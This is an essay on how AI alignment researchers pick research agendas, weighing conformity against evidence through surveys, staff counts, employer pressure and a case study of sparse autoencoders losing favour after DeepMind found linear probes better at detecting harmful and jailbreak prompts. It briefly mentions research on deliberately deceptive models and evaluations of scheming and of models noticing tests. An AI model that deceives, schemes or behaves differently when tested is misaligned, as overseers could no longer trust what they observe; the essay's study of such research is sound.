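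A small calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose nine newcomers must each choose between two agendas, only one of which will work. Each newcomer has a 60% chance of picking the right one by her own judgment, and a senior researcher has a 70% chance. If the newcomers decide separately, an average of 5.4 of them pick the right agenda. If they all follow the senior researcher, the average rises to 6.3 and each newcomer's own chance rises to 70%, but there is a 30% chance that all nine are wrong. If they decided separately and their errors were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 3,800.

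A newcomer who wants to be right does better by following others, even with no desire for approval. But following is much worse for a field that needs at least one person on the right agenda, unless people elsewhere are working on the alternative.

Another commenter on the same post proposes that people who mean to do original research should be especially slow to defer on the subject they specialise in. When someone they trust holds a surprising view, they should treat it as a sign of what is worth investigating, then judge the matter for themselves. This lets them keep some of the benefit of a senior person's experience without simply adopting that person's opinion.

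### A field that drifts towards easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published the best-known recent attack on the field's choice of problems in December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks they work on easy problems instead of the ones that decide whether humanity survives. He takes this claim as given, and he admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking.

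His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a human judge. He produces some modest results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

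An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one, and none of them chooses a problem to please anybody. If 60% of those on the hard problem and 10% of those on the easy one give up each year, then after three years about 3 people remain on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one. More than nine in ten of the remaining researchers then work on the easy problem.

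Wentworth adds a second process, which he calls flinching away. In his example, a researcher called Carol glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, turns to something easier, and then finds a justification. In the most common case, according to Wentworth, she never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her act as if it does. Other people's approval enters his account only here, and it reassures Carol about a choice she has already made. He gives more weight to recruitment, since he believes that student groups bring in people without enough technical training to make progress on the hard problems.

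So the essay mostly offers an alternative to the conformity explanation, though it might seem to accuse the field of following fashion. The two explanations would also be hard to tell apart in a survey, because Alice, who still thinks her first problem is important but now works on something else, would give the same answers as a conformist who had privately preferred that problem.

Wentworth has a stake in the matter, since he praises a conference on alignment theory as one place where people were making progress and wants a separate community for such work. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives a more generous explanation of the same shift, though he too is defending the kind of work he now does. He says theory was the best people could do when there were no capable models to experiment on, and experiments became the better choice once such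 models existed. If he is right, researchers moved because evidence had become easier to get, as they should in a healthy field.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested a cause that Wentworth had left out. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, a mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are like, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. This would be informational influence, and the inference would be a poor one if MIRI's researchers were gloomy for reasons that didn't apply to other people's attempts. It resembles the bandit model's trap, in which one group's discouraging results persuade others to stop testing an option. The commenter also has an agenda to defend, since they consider the aims of agent foundations essential to any serious approach.

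### What employers and funders allow

Several people describe pressure from above. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, quotes a former OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity, fearing professional retaliation. He remembers a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and says most of their comments concerned appearances rather than research quality. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he says, because nobody wants to spend months on work that the company won't let them publish.

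This is the most direct testimony that pressure changes what researchers study, but the pressure comes from an employer with a commercial interest. The colleagues of the researcher he describes might all admire the forbidden project. His account also comes from one unnamed person at one company. Jacob Hilton, who did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer he had been fairly well insulated from commercial concerns, though he expected this would be harder now.

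Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar claim about a whole agenda. He calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, university researchers who work on language models, joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." None of these motives is a wish to agree with one's colleagues. The surge Hendrycks describes would be conformity only if people had adopted the company's view to be liked, and they may just have wanted the jobs and grants.

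Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article criticizes the close ties among Coefficient Giving, its grantees and the AI companies, and this criticism is more credible because it is partly aimed at Transformer's own funder. The article quotes no researcher who admits to changing their research agenda to fit in.

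Former employees have also faced legal limits on what they can say. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), OpenAI had public disputes over contract clauses that barred departing staff from criticising the company and put their shares at risk. In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies called for a "right to warn" the public. The institute knew of no new whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between summer and November 2025, which could mean the company had improved or that people were keeping quiet.

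Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys in which staff said they were afraid of retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports such staff, has questioned people at the leading companies. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. People with such doubts will probably watch how worried their colleagues look, so informational influence is likely even where nobody fears retaliation.

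AIWI has since opened a longer anonymous survey, with Coventry University, for employees of six companies. It includes questions about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI has promised a report. All of this concerns staff who want to report a danger. Someone who is afraid to reveal a safety failure may still be comfortable telling her team that interpretability is a waste of time.

People who campaign on AI policy describe a milder pressure on what they say. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that some people advised his campaign group, ControlAI, to talk about current problems instead of extinction. The group ignored them, and he reports that 112 British lawmakers have supported its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence. If the advisers were afraid of seeming extreme, they overestimated how badly lawmakers would react. But Alfour is defending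 his own group's strategy, and the advisers may have had other reasons.

### The question that nobody has asked

All these surveys and accounts leave out the link between a researcher's private ranking of agendas, her guess at her colleagues' ranking, and what she works on. A survey could cover it with four questions:

1. Which agenda do you spend most of your time on?
2. Given your skills, which would you work on if pay, tools and chances of publication were the same for all of them?
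3. Out of every 100 people who answer this survey, how many will name each agenda in reply to question 2?
4. If you moved to the agenda you named in question 2, would colleagues whose opinion matters to you think less of you?

Question 3 removes two of the weaknesses in AE Studio's survey. Respondents predict the answers of the people taking part, so an unusual sample can't produce a false gap. They also give a number, so the pollster can measure the size of the gap. If 30 in every 100 name a neglected agenda and the average guess is 10, respondents underestimate its support by a factor of three. Question 4 matters because people can be wrong about their colleagues' views without caring what those colleagues think. The people of most interest would give different answers to questions 1 and 2, guess too low on question 3 and say yes to question 4.

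The pollster would also need a better way to find people, because forum posts attract those who read forums and have time to spare. Writing to everyone who had published alignment work in the past two years would at least show how many declined to answer, though it would miss people whose employers don't let them publish. Some of those who feel the most pressure would probably not reply to either invitation.

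## What alignment researchers work on, and when they change course

Researchers leave a public record of their choices that doesn't depend on surveys, through the papers they publish and the occasional announcement that a group is giving up an agenda.

### How many people work on what

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the fullest public count of work in the field. It lists each agenda's papers and blog posts from the year to 30 November 2025, and for most agendas it gives a rough estimate of how many people work on each full time. The table adds up the review's entries under three of its main headings.

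| | Agendas | Outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 384 to 934 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | At least 361 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 14 to 73 |

The staff total for theory leaves out agent foundations, for which the review gives no estimate. The table omits the largest single group, which works on what the review calls iterative alignment, the routine training companies use to bring a model's behaviour closer to what they want. The review estimates this group at more than 500 people "in some sense".

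To find this work, the reviewers collected preprints that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. A language model did a first sort, and people then checked the results by hand, spending about two hours on each entry.

The review listed three of AE Studio's works under titles that didn't exist, and the reviewers replaced the titles after a commenter from the company pointed this out. Two works still appear twice among the 57 outputs on red-teaming (attacking a model to see how it fails). The review also gives two interpretability agendas, "pragmatic" and "other", the same list of names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people, so the staff total probably counts those people twice. The figures are good enough to show that theory is much smaller than the other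 two fields, but not to rank interpretability against evaluations.

This broad pattern matches AE Studio's anonymous survey, whose respondents rated evaluations and interpretability as most promising and theory as least promising. So at this broad level, there is no sign that people work on one thing while privately preferring another.

The relative size of research agendas depends on whether you count papers or people. The review credits sparse coding, its name for sparse autoencoders and similar methods, with 44 outputs from 50 to 100 people. It credits safeguards, the filters and monitors that companies run alongside a model, with 6 outputs from more than 100 people. Companies can build safeguards into products without publishing anything, so anyone who judges which agendas are popular by counting papers will overrate those that are easy to write up.

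### Where experts would put more effort

O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas by multiplying two average ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

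The next table pairs some of these scores with the staff estimates for the most similar agendas in the review. The pairing is approximate because the two lists divide the field differently.

| Area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Score | Staff on similar agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 90 to 210 |
| Evaluating help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 10 to 50 |
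| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 5 to 50 |
| Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.4 | 10 to 15 |
| Understanding how models reason, step by step | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 | 100 to 200 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 20 to 40 |

The number of people working on an area does not always match how highly survey respondents rated it. Respondents rated evaluating deception highly, and many people work on it. They also rated research on groups of AI agents highly, but few people study them. Reverse engineering, the attempt to work out exactly what computation a network performs, is estimated to have more staff than any other interpretability agenda, but the matching survey area scored lower because respondents doubted that $10 million and two years would achieve much.

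Either a fashion for reverse engineering or patience could explain the second gap. A researcher who expects to spend ten years on a problem has little reason to care whether it will be solved in two. All three people who rated the importance of understanding models' reasoning gave it the maximum score of 5. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger and longer programmes.

A lack of money is a plausible cause of the shortage elsewhere. Five of the 31 respondents who prioritised evaluating and monitoring dangerous capabilities wrote, in reply to open questions, that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. The largest agendas also tend to be those that companies need for their products. The review lists "most of the industry" as funding iterative alignment, whereas much of the money for work on groups of agents comes from a few foundations and Google DeepMind.

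The ranking is also too uncertain to rely on much. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people and 53 took part, so between 3 and 16 people rated each of the top areas. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, but only three people rated its importance, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5. Most of the people invited had written the papers that O'Brien and colleagues cited as examples of each area, and the survey asked them to rate areas they knew, so some may have favoured their own subject. If so, the scores partly measure what the respondents already work on, and agreement between effort and ranking proves little.

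O'Brien and colleagues worry that, without such guidance, newcomers and funders will follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing methods. They give this as a reason for the survey, but their results don't test it.

A more recent expert panel, described by MIT Sloan, ranked risks rather than research agendas. In 2026, it judged that very severe harm within five years was most likely to come from false information, concentrated power, competitive pressures, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Technical alignment work could do little about competitive pressures or concentrated power, however its researchers divided themselves among agendas.

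### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Determining whether researchers respond to evidence requires following an agenda through a period when the evidence changed, which counts for a single year can't do. Interpretability is a well-documented case.

At each step of its computation, a language model holds its current state as a long list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A single number seldom means anything by itself, because the network represents far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing by rewriting the list x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

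x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature or latent, and each f is the strength of that pattern in x. The term b is the same for every input. The dictionary size M can be very large (about 131,000 in one set of DeepMind's experiments), but training penalises the autoencoder both for reconstructing x poorly and for using many features at once, so nearly every f is zero. If the method works, one feature might represent question marks and another an intention to deceive.

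Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks that many people took up the method as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous. The plan would have been very valuable if it had worked.

The method spread quickly. In autumn 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and then a team at Anthropic, reported finding readable features in small language models. By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had two main goals, scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. It described these goals in a progress update that it said was inspired by the Anthropic team's monthly updates. In May, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 in June, and that summer DeepMind released a large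 public set of autoencoders for its Gemma models.

At this stage, researchers mostly judged an autoencoder by its reconstruction scores and by whether people or other models could explain its features. Nobody knew the "true" features of a language model, so researchers could not check the autoencoder's features against them.

### DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported the results of testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious goals, it should already make something possible that simpler tools could not do. They chose a problem that people outside interpretability care about, detecting harmful intent in users' messages to a chatbot, even when the messages use jailbreaks.

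The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The team expected detectors that used a few meaningful features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

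The rival method was a linear probe, about the simplest detector there is. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's state, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

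The detectors built on features did worse. With a single feature, they couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20, they did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Fitting a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's state, instead of the state itself, lowered performance by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder was therefore discarding information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

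Sparse autoencoders did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because all the training prompts that contained questions were harmless. The team removed this clue, which also kept it from misleading the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But other researchers had caught similar flaws with simpler methods.

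Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening, though not enough by themselves to make them change course, but they also had other groups' results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, including spotting low-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their findings as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Other groups had reported poor results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model, steer its behaviour or detect deception. However, a team at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

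These results are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team also worked on the paper with Kantamneni. Still, the negative findings covered different tasks, and Smith and colleagues gave more weight to the overall pattern than to any one failure. They argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where it clearly did better.

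They therefore gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, eleven months after describing it as their main focus. They turned to comparing models before and after further training, and to studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive and models that reason at length before answering. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. They didn't call the method useless, and said they might return to it if somebody made progress on its central flaws.

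The team even shared unfinished work, a change to the training method that removed features which fire very often and seem to mean nothing. When a reader objected that the change might hide real structure, a member of the team agreed this was plausible and said they would have checked further if they had continued the work.

### Doubters and defenders

Some people had raised doubts earlier. In 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger reported that publicly available autoencoders for a small model struggled to match its raw neurons at separating two facts about the same city. In early 2025, Lee Sharkey, who had helped introduce the method in 2023, and many colleagues listed its flaws. One commenter on the DeepMind post recalled a 2023 project that had found that linear probes and other simple directions worked very well for classification. The project's results became one figure in a larger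 paper, and the commenter wished they had publicized them more.

None of these doubters reported hiding an opinion for fear of colleagues' disapproval. They seem to have published what they had, and others paid it little attention while the method was becoming popular. Even if no one was seeking approval, this was a failure of communication, and it delayed DeepMind's eventual comparison of the method with simple ones.

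Marks defended a narrower use of the method. In the discussion of the post, he said that he too had become less impressed with it, because simpler tools had done well on tasks where he had used autoencoders. But he had never relied on a complete list of features, and had written in 2024 that a rough understanding of a model might be enough to be useful. He thought people who had hoped for completeness should change their minds a lot. He hoped to use interpretability where researchers have no labelled examples of what they want to remove. In one experiment, he removed gender from a system that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, without any data that separated gender from occupation, which a linear probe would need.

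Another commenter questioned the test. A linear probe learns the concept that the labels define, whereas an autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts that the model uses, and the model's representation of harm may differ slightly from the labellers' definition. On that view, a fairer test would be how well the autoencoder predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. The objection has some merit, and Smith and colleagues admitted that they were now less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the probe. But a company that wants to catch harmful prompts needs to use its own definition of harm, and the linear probe worked better for that purpose.

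Work on the method continued. In the same month, Anthropic published a study that used tools closely related to sparse autoencoders to trace how one of its Claude models reached its answers. DeepMind released new autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, so it had kept the tool but given up most of the research on improving it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists more outputs for sparse coding than for any other agenda except red-teaming, and describes its funders as "everyone, roughly".

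That count can't show that the field is ignoring bad news, though it gives that impression. If a project takes nine months from start to publication, work on every output in the review's year began before the DeepMind post appeared. Many of the 44 outputs also criticise the method or try to repair it, which is what Smith and colleagues said future work should do.

### Evidence, imitation or inertia

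The DeepMind team's departure from the method fits learning from shared evidence better than any alternative. The team made a prediction, tested it, found the opposite and combined its result with those of other groups. It also left while the method was still popular, which a strongly conformist team would not have done. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, simulated researchers who know that B is better stay on A when enough of their neighbours do.

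However, these were not typical researchers. Nanda is among the best-known people in interpretability, and the team had secure jobs at a large company. Like some of the students in Asch's experiments, the team also had an ally, because Kantamneni's group was reaching similar conclusions. A student whose supervisor had built a reputation on sparse autoencoders would have had more to lose by expressing the same opinion. The post's reception suggests that the team suffered little for it, at least in public. LessWrong's moderators promoted the post to their front-page selection, partly because it reported negative results.

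The rise of the method is harder to classify. DeepMind took it up after Anthropic had made it prominent, and DeepMind's researchers openly admired Anthropic's way of reporting progress, which looks like following a leading group. But Anthropic had published its findings, so the researchers could judge the features for themselves, and their motive may have been entirely informational.

Interpretability researchers published a great deal of evidence, but it was about the wrong thing. In bandit-model terms, they recorded a success whenever an autoencoder accurately rebuilt an AI model's state or produced features that people could read, although they wanted a tool that would make AI systems safer. Sharing these results faster would not have corrected opinions of the method's usefulness, because the results contained almost no information about it. This wasn't quite an information cascade either,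 because people in a cascade hide their evidence by copying one another.

Heavy investment in sparse autoencoders could also have been a reasonable gamble. Suppose a line of work has one chance in ten of being worth 20 times as much as the ordinary alternative, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is twice that of the alternative, so a researcher who cares only about results will join it. If poor results cut the chance to one in forty, the expected value falls to half that of the alternative, and she should leave. Smith and colleagues similarly say that the large investment made most sense while sparse autoencoders might have transformed the whole subject. The gamble justifies many people joining, but not the long delay before anyone carefully compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes little compute to train.

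Some outsiders treated the method's popularity as evidence in its favour. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a self-described outsider guessed that half of all research on the inner workings of models concerned sparse autoencoders, and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. Their number is weak evidence if most of them took up the method because a few respected groups had, just as matching forecasts are weak evidence if many people borrowed them from one writer. Someone who replied had barely changed their mind, because their view of the method was already modest.

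The researchers who kept working on the method are the hardest to judge. Marks had a reason to stay that the new evidence did not undermine, as did anyone who thought the flaws could be fixed. Others may have stayed because their funding, code or half-finished papers depended on the method, or because their colleagues still admired it. Telling these motives apart requires knowing what each researcher thought of the method's prospects before and after the negative results, and when each began or dropped a project. Few researchers have published this information, and those who lost faith in the method but continued for the sake of their colleagues would have had little reason to publish it.
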